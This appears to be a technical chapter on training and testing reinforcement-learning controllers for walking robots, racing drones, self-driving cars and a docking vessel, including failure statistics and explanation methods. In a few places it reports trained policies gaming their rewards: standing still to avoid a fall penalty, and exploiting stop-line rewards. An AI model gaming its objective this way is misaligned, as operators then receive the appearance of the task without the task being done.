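To see why this helps, suppose a docking simulator includes random wind that the policy cannot sense, and a competent approach returns 450 in calm air and 350 in a gale. A critic without wind data predicts 400 every time, so the same ordinary thruster command gets an advantage of +50 on calm days and −50 on windy ones, and both numbers are noise. A critic that receives the wind as an input predicts 450 or 350, and the advantage is 0. The policy still cannot react to wind it cannot sense, and the crew cannot use this critic to warn of problems on the ship, because some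 of its inputs exist only in the simulator.

A *curriculum* starts with easy conditions and makes them harder as the policy improves. Rudin and colleagues gave every robot its own difficulty level. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8 m square of terrain moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down. Across the levels, step height rose from 5 to 20 cm and slope from 0 to 25 degrees. Robots that passed the top level restarted at a random one, so that the policy would not get worse on easier terrain. The distribution of robots across levels also measures progress independently of the reward.

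### Walking robots for space

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested randomisation on a physical Go2. Training used PPO on 8,192 simulated robots for 250 million steps and took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. One policy trained with foot friction fixed at 1.0, and another with it between 0.6 and 1.0. Both trained with random variations in the robot's body.

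On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the first policy and in none with the second. If it were equally likely to fall with either policy, all three falls would still happen with the first about one time in ten, so this result alone is weak evidence of a difference. On carpet, the two policies performed about the same.

The effect was larger on a slope in an Ottawa hall built to resemble the Moon's surface. A policy trained with no randomisation, and only on flat ground, fell in nine of ten trials while crossing the side of the slope. The policy trained with random friction fell in some trials. A third policy, trained on slopes that steepened in stages up to 20 degrees, never fell, but it either crossed or stopped halfway and stood still. The researchers suggest that it had learned to avoid the penalty for falling, much as an early docking policy waits off the quay.

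All the hardware tests used one type of robot on Earth. The hall reproduces lunar ground but not lunar gravity, which is about a sixth of Earth's and would change every step. The work shows how quickly a laboratory can now train a robust walking policy, but it provides very little evidence yet about walking on the Moon.

### Racing drones against champions

Randomising the simulator is not always enough. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races through a course of seven gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Conventional software and a neural network that detects the gates estimate where the drone is. A policy trained with PPO then turns 31 numbers (the drone's state, the corners of the next gate and the previous action) into a total thrust and three rates of rotation. A PID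 controller converts these into motor commands, and the simulator reproduced that controller's output to within 1%.

Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation, with no randomisation of the drone's physics. The researchers then flew the policy on the real course for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They built two error models from these recordings. One generates plausible mistakes in the position estimate, and the other averages the five most similar recorded moments to supply the acceleration that the simulator lacked. A further 20 million steps in the corrected simulator produced the racing policy.

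Kaufmann and colleagues compared this method with others in simulation. A policy with standard randomisation and a model predictive controller both did well in an idealised simulator, where the predictive controller was the fastest. With realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, neither could finish a lap. The test gave Swift an advantage, because the realistic sensor errors came from the same kind of real flights used in its training. The researchers acknowledge this, and in a second test they gave the other methods the sensor error model too. The others improved, but only Swift finished the course reliably. A drone at its physical limits has no spare thrust to fly cautiously, which may be why randomisation helps a walking robot more.

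In real races, Swift won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all champions, and flew the fastest race by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. Swift won most of its races despite losing 8 of 25 after collisions, but that failure rate would be unacceptable for almost any other machine.

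The evidence is also narrow. The researchers fitted the aerodynamics to flights on this one course. Swift did not train to recover from a crash and takes no account of its opponent, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. At 100 km/h it travels 1.1 m during its 40-millisecond reaction time, so position errors that would not matter to a ship determine whether it hits a gate.

### Driving by self-play

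Other road users are harder to simulate than air. In *self-play*, copies of the policy also control the other road users, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), with a system called Gigaflow and a variant of PPO. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow trains one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists without recordings of human driving, and extra inputs vary how the copies behave. All of them share the same bicycle-like equations of motion, so a simulated pedestrian cannot step sideways. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals.

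The results of Gigaflow and the work that followed it come from simulated driving benchmarks. CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is a driving planner trained with PPO but without self-play. It rewards progress along the route instead of using the usual sum of many terms, and a violation reduces that reward or ends the episode. The researchers found that PPO failed with a popular summed reward when they used larger minibatches, but worked with the simple one.

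*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies intended to drive in Tartu, Estonia, by self-play on a map of that city alone. They performed worse than Gigaflow on two simulated benchmarks. According to the paper, this was likely because they exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault follows directly from self-play, because a policy trained only with copies of itself learns to rely on other vehicles giving way as it would. *SPACeR* (2025) counts this divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

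*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures how much collision rates fall when training includes more maps or some human driving. The other cars in the tests followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. The collision rate was 46.6% with 10 training maps, 10.1% with 1,000 and 7.6% with 50,000, so the last fiftyfold increase in maps removed only a quarter of the remaining collisions. At 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate from 34.6% to 22.4%, and three hours did no better than 30 minutes. These results are useful for choosing training data, but even the lowest collision rate is far higher than a road authority could accept, and it was measured in simulated traffic.

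### What the docking simulator leaves untested

The docking vessel's simulator models motion only in the horizontal plane, with constant damping and no wind or wave forces.

With constant damping, drag grows in proportion to speed, whereas much of the drag on a real hull grows with the square of speed. As an invented example, suppose the two formulas agree at 1 m/s, where drag alone would slow the vessel by 1 m/s per minute, and the vessel is drifting towards the quay at 0.5 m/s with its thrusters off. With proportional drag it stops after 30 m. With square-law drag it has covered 75 m after five minutes and is still moving at 0.14 m/s. A real hull lies somewhere between, so a policy trained with proportional drag may brake too late. As with the spring on the robot's leg, randomising the damping constant would help only partly, because no constant makes one formula into the other.

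Wind exposes a different weakness. A 15 m/s wind on 300 m² of hull and superstructure pushes with roughly

½ × 1.2 × 300 × 15² = 40,500 newtons

The vessel's thrusters may well be strong enough to resist the wind, but a policy trained in still air has learned that a vessel lying at the berth needs no net force. The wind therefore moves the vessel until the position error is large enough for the policy to command the 40 kN that balances the wind. A cruise control without an integral term settles below its set speed on a hill for the same reason, but the vessel's error matters more because the quay is close. The policy has no memory and no wind sensor, so more training cannot teach it the missing correction. An engineer would have to add random wind to the simulator and give the policy either a wind measurement or a short history of the vessel's motion and its own commands.

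| Missing from the simulator | What remains untested | A way to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a thruster to swivel and build up force | Manoeuvres that rely on sudden changes of thrust | Log the real thrusters' responses and add the lag to the simulator |
| Water trapped between hull and quay, and thruster wash reflected from the wall | The last few metres, where contact happens | Measure the sideways force beside a real quay; vary it in training |
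| Waves, roll and pitch | Steadiness at the berth, and sensors that tilt with the ship | Add motion recorded at the harbour |

A ship simulation is easier to check against the real machine than a legged robot simulation, because a ship's path changes smoothly and satellite positioning records it, so an engineer can compare real and simulated tracks directly. An afternoon of coasting to a stop from several speeds would be enough to determine the shape of the drag curve. Hard contact with a quay is more difficult to check, because nobody will deliberately cause it to make the recordings, which are the ones that matter most.

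The 2021 journal article on dynamic positioning reports tests of a PPO-trained controller in simulation and in sea trials with a scale model. The trials are evidence that such a policy can still work when transferred from a digital twin to the sea. However, they tested holding a position, which does not involve arriving at speed or moving alongside a wall. A scale model also leaves open how drag would affect a full-size vessel. At one-twentieth scale, motion is about 4.5 times faster if the waves are to scale, and the friction of water on the hull does not shrink in proportion.

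An engineer could move a docking policy to a full-size vessel in stages. After the coasting tests and a refit of the simulator, the vessel can dock at an imaginary quay in open water, with the quay's coordinates fed into the policy's obstacle inputs. The policy can then fail repeatedly without damage, and the crew can count the contacts. The imaginary quay reflects no thruster wash and traps no water, so the last stage still needs a real wall, good fenders, calm weather and a captain ready to override the policy.

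## Testing the trained policy

Repeating the training of a docking policy with identical settings gives a different policy, so an engineer has to choose which one to try at a real quay. The policies differ because the program draws the network's starting weights, the exploration noise and the vessel's starting positions from a random number generator, which is initialised with a number called the *seed*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms.

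### Choosing one set of weights

Results averaged over training seeds describe the training method, but the vessel runs a single set of weights, which may perform better or worse than the average. The controller to test consists of those weights, the stored normalisation constants, the command scaling and the control rate, with exploration noise switched off.

Engineers usually train with several seeds and keep the best result. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, with three seeds for each of four ways of training the Go2 robot. This is a sensible way to get a good controller, but the chosen policy's score is probably too high, because the choice depends partly on luck in the test. Retesting that policy under fresh conditions removes the bias.

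Training scores are a poor basis for choosing a policy. Wu and colleagues trained their policies in one simulator and scored them in another, with varied terrain, friction, payload, motor delay and sensor noise. The policies that reached the hardest terrain in training did not always score best. For one policy that had looked good in training but did badly on the real robot, they also compared both simulators with motion-capture recordings. The measure of how well the robot followed speed commands was off by 0.088 on average in the training simulator and by 0.056 in the other. A comparison on one policy is weak evidence, but the idea is sound, since testing in a second simulator exposes policies that exploit errors found only in the first. It does not expose errors that both share, as when two docking simulators both leave out the wind.

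### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. For very small n, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. Wu and colleagues count a terrain level as passable if more than 80% of five runs reach the goal, which means all five must. Five clean runs still leave room for a failure rate of up to 45%, so this test is good enough for ranking policies but not for deciding whether one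 is safe.

For the docking vessel, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dockings without a failure. At up to 2,500 steps each, that is up to 75 million simulated steps, more than twelve times the 6 million used in training. Running 75 million steps would take about 18 minutes at 70,000 steps a second, the speed of the 270-gram walking robot's simulator. On a real vessel sending one command per second, the same number of steps would take about 870 days of continuous docking.

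A failure during the test does not have to end it, provided the engineer decided beforehand how many to allow.

| Failures allowed | Dockings needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The longer tests reject good policies less often. A policy that fails on average once in 100,000 dockings would fail the 30,000-docking test about 26% of the time, but the longer test that allows one failure only about 8% of the time. An engineer who instead extends the test after each failure gives a bad policy extra chances to pass. Retraining after a failure produces new weights, so the count starts again from zero.

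Choosing among seeds can also make the test result misleading. Suppose an engineer runs the 30,000-docking test on twenty policies, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 dockings. Each policy has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The engineer should choose the policy with one set of runs and test it with another.

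The runs must also be independent. With the exploration noise off and nothing random in the simulator, the same starting position always produces the same docking, so a thousand repeats from one position count as one run. Each run needs a fresh random draw of position, heading, current and whatever else varies.

The most serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the conditions the engineer sampled, in the proportions in which they occurred in the test. Suppose one real docking in ten takes place in strong wind, and the policy hits the quay in 1% of those. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound obtained from 30,000 collision-free dockings in still air. The bound is also an average over the sampled conditions. If one test in a thousand starts in an awkward corner of the harbour, 30,000 dockings include about 30 from that corner. Even if all 30 finish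 without a failure, the failure rate there could be as high as about 10%.

### Counting miles on the road

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20% better would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

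Counting events more common than deaths reduces the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver and found fewer injury crashes than their benchmark for human drivers. This is direct evidence from real roads, but the company produced it and could do so only after putting the cars into service. The mileage was also about a fifth of what the calculation for deaths requires, and a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if the two kinds of crash have similar causes. A ship operator has less of this evidence because there are far fewer dockings in a harbour than car journeys in a city.

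The other refinement is to make every simulated mile count for more by spending the test where failures are likely.

### Searching for failures

The simplest test of a trained policy is to run it through a library of fixed scenarios, such as past accidents, awkward geometry and situations where earlier versions failed. Repeating this after every change takes little effort and catches old faults that come back. However, the library contains only situations that somebody has thought of, and engineers can end up tuning the controller to pass the test.

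*Importance sampling* keeps the random test but raises the share of dangerous conditions, and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = (real frequency of the conditions) / (their frequency in the test)

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of real dockings, and the engineer puts them in half of 10,000 test dockings. If 50 of the 5,000 gusty dockings fail and no calm ones do, each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 dockings to collect 50 failures. The smaller test depends on knowing how often gusts really occur and on guessing correctly that they cause the failures. A calm-weather failure would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single one would nearly triple the estimate.

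In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to create dangerous moments, and corrected for the rarity of those moments in a similar way. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

An engineer can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for neural network controllers on ANYmal in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They trained a second policy, also with PPO, to make the robot fall by pushing it, adding errors to its orientation estimate, or giving it awkward speed commands. They limited the size of these disturbances and how fast they could change, based on experience in the field.

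The first tests used a simple controller walking on flat ground. Four standard push tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned search, with the same limit on force, made the robot fall every time. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below 0.3%. That bound is correct for random pushes, but a random test almost never produces the particular sequence of pushes that topples the robot. In another test, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics had five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall, using a joystick to control the pushes, and three succeeded.

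The harder target was a controller that had been part of a winning entry to an underground robotics competition. Within the chosen limits, no single type of disturbance made it fall, but any two together did, so tests that vary one thing at a time would have missed the weakness. The real robot also fell when tested with a combination of orientation errors and speed commands. It fell with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees, as the simulation had predicted. On flat indoor ground, the robot's own estimate of its orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, so errors of that size are realistic, but the experiment does not show how often they would occur in the harmful order by chance.

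Shi and colleagues then continued the controller's training with a 5% chance of meeting the learned disturbances instead of random ones. A new search could not make the retrained controller fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its accuracy in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. Retraining may only replace one weakness with another, though. When they deliberately limited the search on the simple controller to pushes from one side and retrained it on those, the next search made it fall with pushes from the other side. They state that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. The method also made a model predictive controller fall in simulation, so readable controllers need this kind of test too.

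Each of these searches tends to settle on one way of making the robot fall. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a search for many kinds of trouble instead. The researchers represented each piece of simulated ground with 64 numbers, ran the robot over it 20 times, and sorted the results by turning errors, speed errors, stumbles, hard footfalls and body collisions. For each combination of these, the program kept the worst terrain it found. In eight hours on two graphics cards, about 4 million runs produced 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie. One terrain showed that Cassie veered to one side on a platform of a particular width, a fault the researchers had not expected and might never have tested for by hand.

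They then continued training the same controller in three ways and tested the results on terrains left out of the training.

| Robot and test terrain | Further training on standard terrain | Half standard, half hard random terrain | Half standard, half terrain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, standard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, from the search | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
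| ANYmal, standard | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, from the search | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

The search helped most where standard training was weakest, but hard random terrain gave ANYmal most of the gain with far less effort. The percentages are the share of runs in which the robot's body hit nothing, so a robot that stops in front of an obstacle and stays there counts as a success. All the runs were in simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

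For the docking vessel, a search for failures could vary the wind, current, position error and starting point together, within limits that a harbour pilot considers possible. The engineer retrains the policy on the failures and repeats the search until it finds none that matter. It is worth fixing the weights and starting the 30,000 random dockings only after that, under conditions used in neither the training nor the search. The search comes first because random dockings reveal rare faults slowly, but the random dockings are still needed to estimate the failure rate.

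### Two studies of ship guidance

Published tests of PPO on ships are much smaller than this. Meyer and colleagues trained a simulated vessel to follow a path around fixed obstacles. Their reward is a weighted sum of a term for following the path and a term for keeping clear of obstacles. The weight w on the path is also an input to the network, so an operator can make the vessel more or less cautious without retraining. After about 4 million training steps, they tested one network at nine settings of w, with 100 episodes at each. Each episode had a new winding path about 400 m long and 20 circular obstacles with an average radius of 30 m. The last column of the table is a 95% upper bound calculated from their counts.

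| Weight w on the path | Episodes that reached the goal | Average distance from the path | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 of 100 | 22 m | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88 of 100 | 23 m | 19% |
| 0.1 | 95 of 100 | 27 m | 10% |
| 0.01 | 98 of 100 | 34 m | 6% |
| 0.001 | 99 of 100 | 41 m | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 100 of 100 | 81 m | 3% |

The lowest result, 84 of 100, came at w = 0.9. With 100 episodes per setting, the difference between 84 and 87 could easily be due to chance, but the rise towards 100 is too large and steady for that. The vessel became more reliable by staying away from the path. At the most cautious setting it sometimes went around the whole cluster of obstacles, and an average distance of 81 m from the planned path would put a vessel aground in many harbour channels.

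Meyer and colleagues count an episode as a success if the vessel reaches the goal, and they give no separate collision rate. An episode could also end without a collision, when the accumulated reward fell below −5,000, so the 13 failures at w = 1 may not all be collisions. A harbour authority would need the two kinds of failure counted separately, because a collision is more dangerous than a failure to reach the goal. The sea was calm, nothing else moved, the test courses came from the same generator as the training courses, and the vessel did not have to follow any traffic rules.

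Several of the same researchers added traffic rules in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021). COLREGs are the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The researchers focused on three of them. Under rule 14, two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. Under rule 15, when two ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way. Rule 16 requires the ship giving way to act early and substantially.

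They did not program these rules. For every ship within sensor range, the reward subtracts ten times a risk score:

risk = 0.3 · √(c · t) + 0.3 · d + 0.2 · b + 0.2 · v

Here c rates how close the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, t how soon that will happen, d how far apart they are now, b the direction of the other ship, and v whether the other ship is heading towards the vessel. The most dangerous value of each rating is 1. A ship that will pass within 320 m has c = 1, one that will pass at 910 m has c = 0.25, and one that will pass at 1,500 m or more has c = 0. Ships on the starboard side get a higher b, so in a head-on meeting the policy loses less reward by turning to starboard and leaving the other ship to port.

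The collision rate in training was near zero after about 4,000 episodes. The researchers then tested three types of encounter with one other ship (head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port), running 100 episodes of each and varying the angles by up to 5 degrees. They report correct behaviour in all 300 episodes. This gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for each type of encounter, but only within that narrow range of angles, in calm water and with a single ship that holds its course.

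The tests closest to real traffic used terrain from the Trondheim fjord and ship movements recorded by the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their position and speed. The vessel crossed a fjord about 12 km wide through crossing traffic, joined two-way traffic in a narrow entrance, and navigated among hundreds of small islands. Larsen and colleagues show example tracks but no success or collision rates for these tests. The tracks make it plausible that the policy copes with unfamiliar geography, but readers cannot tell how many other runs went wrong. The other ships replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the vessel, whereas a real officer might turn at the same moment as the vessel.

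They left out rules that are important for safety. They quote rule 6, on safe speed, and rule 8, on how to act to avoid a collision, but set both aside as hard to quantify. Rule 8 requires a change of course to be large enough for the other ship to notice. The reward has no term for this, so training does not penalise a series of small turns that keeps the risk score low, even if the other crew cannot tell what the vessel is doing. Rule 13, on overtaking, and rule 17, on the ship that has right of way, were not among their targets either. Rule 17 applies to the test with a ship crossing from port, where the vessel should normally hold its course and speed. Because the rule was not a target, the 100% for that encounter does not show whether the vessel did what the other crew would expect.

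### Deciding what counts as a failure

All the calculations above require each run to be marked as a pass or a fail. This is fairly easy for docking, because a program can apply the success criterion that the engineer fixed before training, but it is hard to do for traffic rules. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues at DNV, a company that checks ships against technical standards, point out in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025) that the regulations deliberately use flexible terms such as "safe speed" and "ample time". Other researchers have translated parts of the rules into logical formulas or scoring systems, but Vasanthan and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. A tester who defines a "readily apparent" turn as one of at least 20 degrees can count failures, but the failure rate then depends on that threshold.

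A program still has to judge most of the runs, because watching 30,000 dockings at one minute each would take 500 hours. Vasanthan and colleagues describe a prototype test system, built at DNV, in which a program generates encounters, simulates and scores them, and uses the scores to create more encounters of the kinds the ship handled badly. People set up the tests, check samples of the results and investigate the odd ones. The samples should include runs that the program passed, because otherwise nobody would notice if a scoring error counted failures as passes and made the 3/n bound wrong.

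## Explaining what the policy does

Tests can show how often the docking policy fails in the tested conditions, but not why it turns where it does or whether it would do the same beside an unfamiliar quay. An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it and how much time they have.

### Developer, operator and assessor

Gjærum and colleagues describe two kinds of people who read explanations of a policy. Developers work in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, and want every detail because they are looking for situations where the policy fails. Operators are responsible for a real vessel and must decide whether to take over. They know ships but may have no training in data analysis, and they have other displays to watch. If a vessel is 15 m from the quay, approaching at 0.5 m/s, and full reverse thrust can stop it within 5 m, the operator has 20 seconds to notice a problem, understand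 it and act.

An assessor deciding whether the vessel may enter service has weeks rather than seconds to study the explanations, but needs to know how often they are wrong. Attributions credit each input with a share of a command. In their preliminary study of the same vessel, Gjærum and colleagues write that attributions cannot fully explain a policy but can be an important part of technical assurance.

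| | Developer | Operator | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Where does the policy go wrong, and why? | Should I take over now? | Do the stated reasons support the claim that the vessel is safe? |
| Time available | Hours or days | Seconds | Weeks |
| Detail needed | Every input at every step | A few quantities, drawn on a picture of the vessel | The method, its measured error and the cases where it fails |
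| Result of a wrong explanation | A wasted experiment | A missed or needless intervention | Approval of an unsafe vessel |

### Crediting the inputs

*Feature attribution* scores how much each of the policy's inputs contributed to a command. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, work on any controller because they only need to change the inputs and record how the output changes.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory. It sets the inputs to typical values, restores the actual values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. For example, a thruster's command might be 10 kN when speed and obstacle distance both have typical values, −6 kN with only the actual speed, 4 kN with only the actual obstacle distance, and −20 kN with both actual values. Restoring the speed changes the command by −16 kN if it comes first and by −24 kN if it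 comes second, so SHAP credits speed with the average, −20 kN. The same calculation credits obstacle distance with −10 kN, and the two credits add up to the full change of −30 kN.

The docking policy uses eight inputs in normal running, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of actual and typical values. If the program tries 100 sets of typical values for each combination, one explanation takes 25,600 runs of the network. Sampling the combinations can save time, but Gjærum and colleagues still call SHAP very demanding. SHAP also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is untrue in a harbour. The berth lies against the quay, so a vessel at the berth always has an obstacle beside it. But SHAP may combine a position at the berth with an obstacle 300 m away, and the network's response to this impossible state then counts towards the explanation.

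LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples random states near the current one, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving nearer states more weight. The coefficients show which inputs matter near that state. LIME has to fit a new model for every state it explains, and the explanation can depend on how widely it samples.

Gjærum and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest developer can hide a model's bias from both methods. The altered inputs that these methods use are often so unrealistic that the model can detect them and respond differently. An assessor who receives explanations from the company seeking approval should take this possibility seriously.

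### Building a linear model tree

To get explanations during a docking, Gjærum and colleagues approximate the whole policy once, in advance, with a *linear model tree*, a decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

1. Run the policy from many starting points and record every state with the five commands it produced.
2. Put all the records in one group. Try dividing it at various values of one input, such as "berth less than 30 m ahead", and fit linear formulas to each half. Keep the division that leaves the smallest squared error between the formulas and the network's commands.
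3. Divide further, choosing next the group where a division promises most, until the tree reaches a set number of leaves or no valid division remains.
4. Store five formulas in each leaf, one for each command.

The tree uses the same eight inputs. For each new state, the program follows the tests down to a leaf and evaluates the formulas there.

The procedure is greedy, so it never finds a good division that becomes available only after a poor one. Gjærum and colleagues slightly randomise the thresholds so that repeated runs explore different trees. They also fix the order in which the program may use the inputs, starting with the position and heading relative to the berth, then the obstacle, then the speeds. They chose this order to match how guidance systems work and did not systematically test others.

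### One leaf worked through

An invented leaf covers states where the berth is less than 30 m ahead, the nearest obstacle is less than 10 m away and the vessel is moving forward faster than 0.5 m/s. Its formula for one azimuth thruster's force, in kilonewtons, has a constant of 4 and the coefficients below. The other four coefficients are zero.

| Input | Value | Coefficient | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
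| Distance to the berth, ahead | 20 m | 0.8 | 16 | 24% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 8 m | 1.5 | 12 | 18% |
| Forward speed | 0.9 m/s | −40 | −36 | −54% |
| Heading error | 0.1 rad | −30 | −3 | −4% |

The products and the constant add up to −7 kN, a gentle reverse thrust. Each share is a product divided by the sum of the products' absolute values, which is 67 here. An operator would read that the thruster is braking mainly because of the vessel's speed.

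The shares depend on where each scale has its zero. Suppose the engineer had recorded speed relative to a harbour limit of 1 m/s. The value would be −0.1, the product would be +4, and the constant would change from 4 to −36. The formula would be equivalent and the command would still be −7 kN, but speed's share would be +11%, so speed would appear to be a minor reason for pushing forward.

In the preliminary docking study, the attributions at the berth were largest for the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those inputs were among the ones still changing. But the position inputs are close to zero at the berth. Unless the program had shifted them beforehand, their attributions would also be close to zero, however strongly the policy responds to them. A developer who suspects that the vessel holds its position relative to the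 quay instead of the berthing point can test this by moving the obstacle in the simulator.

The shares also leave out the tests that led to the leaf, even though those tests selected the formula. If a leaf's formula is only a constant, there is nothing to divide, so the method gives no explanation.

### How closely the trees followed the docking policy

For the main study, Gjærum and colleagues ran the PPO policy from 1,000 starting points, using 800 to build the trees, 50 to validate them and 150 to test them. They compared a 100-leaf and a 312-leaf tree, both built with the fixed order of inputs, and a 467-leaf tree built without it. The table gives the average difference between each tree's command and the network's, as a percentage of the command's range.

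| Command | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered | 467 leaves, unordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, azimuth thruster 1 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| Force, azimuth thruster 2 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Angle, azimuth thruster 1 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Angle, azimuth thruster 2 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Force, tunnel thruster | 1.8% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Even the 100-leaf tree was more accurate than the 467-leaf tree, so the order of inputs mattered more than tree size. Ordering also cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 seconds to 118.

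For the first azimuth thruster, the 312-leaf tree's errors average 3.6 kN in size, with a standard deviation of 7.8 kN. The average is 46% of the standard deviation, whereas it would be about 80% if the errors followed a bell curve, so most errors are very small and a few are much larger. The averages do not show where in the harbour the large errors occur.

Because different thruster settings can have the same effect, Gjærum and colleagues also compared the total force and turning moment produced by the trees and the PPO policy, and found them very similar but not identical. When they let the trees steer the vessel, some failed dockings that the policy completed. The paper's text and figure captions are inconsistent about which trees finished, so the example tracks do not show which tree steers best. A count of successes over the 150 test starts would have shown this.

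The preliminary study's tree had 681 leaves and failed about 3% more often than the PPO policy over 1,000 random starts. In most of the dockings where only the tree failed, the tree and the policy had moved in very similar ways, so Gjærum and colleagues argue that the explanations remain useful.

A tree that docks the vessel badly may still describe the network well along the network's own path. While the network steers, the tree only has to be accurate in the states the network visits, which are where the records come from. When the tree steers, its small errors can take the vessel to states with few records, where its errors grow.

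### Whether the tree explains the network

The formulas in a leaf describe the tree, and they may not explain the network's commands even when the tree's commands are similar. Gjærum (2023), in a doctoral thesis on explaining autonomous agents in real time, accepts that how valid the explanations are depends on how similar the tree is to the network.

A formula that gives similar commands to the policy may still explain them wrongly. Suppose all the records in one leaf come from straight approaches in which the quay is always 2 m nearer than the berthing point. A formula containing 3 × (distance to the berth) then gives the same commands as one containing 3 × (distance to the quay) + 6, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. A reader of the first formula would conclude that the vessel slows down because it is arriving, while a reader of the second would conclude that it slows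 down because a wall is close. The difference would matter if a barge were moored beside the berth, since the two formulas could then give different commands.

A tree's command can also change abruptly when the vessel's state crosses a threshold and a different leaf applies, as Gjærum and colleagues observed, whereas the network's commands change gradually as the vessel moves. The attributions change abruptly at the same moment, so an operator's display could switch the main reason for a command from speed to heading although nothing about the vessel had noticeably changed.

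The other obstacle is size. The 312-leaf tree has 14,040 coefficients and constants (312 × 5 × 9), compared with the network's 166,405 parameters. A person can trace any single command through at most 12 tests and one formula, but Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that all their trees are too large to follow as a whole, and conclude that the choice between them should depend on accuracy alone. Their method can therefore explain individual commands but does not give an assessor a readable version of the policy.

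Attribution methods cannot identify a cause that is missing from the policy's inputs. If wind pushes the docking vessel towards the quay, the display will attribute the policy's response to position and speed, because the policy has no wind input.

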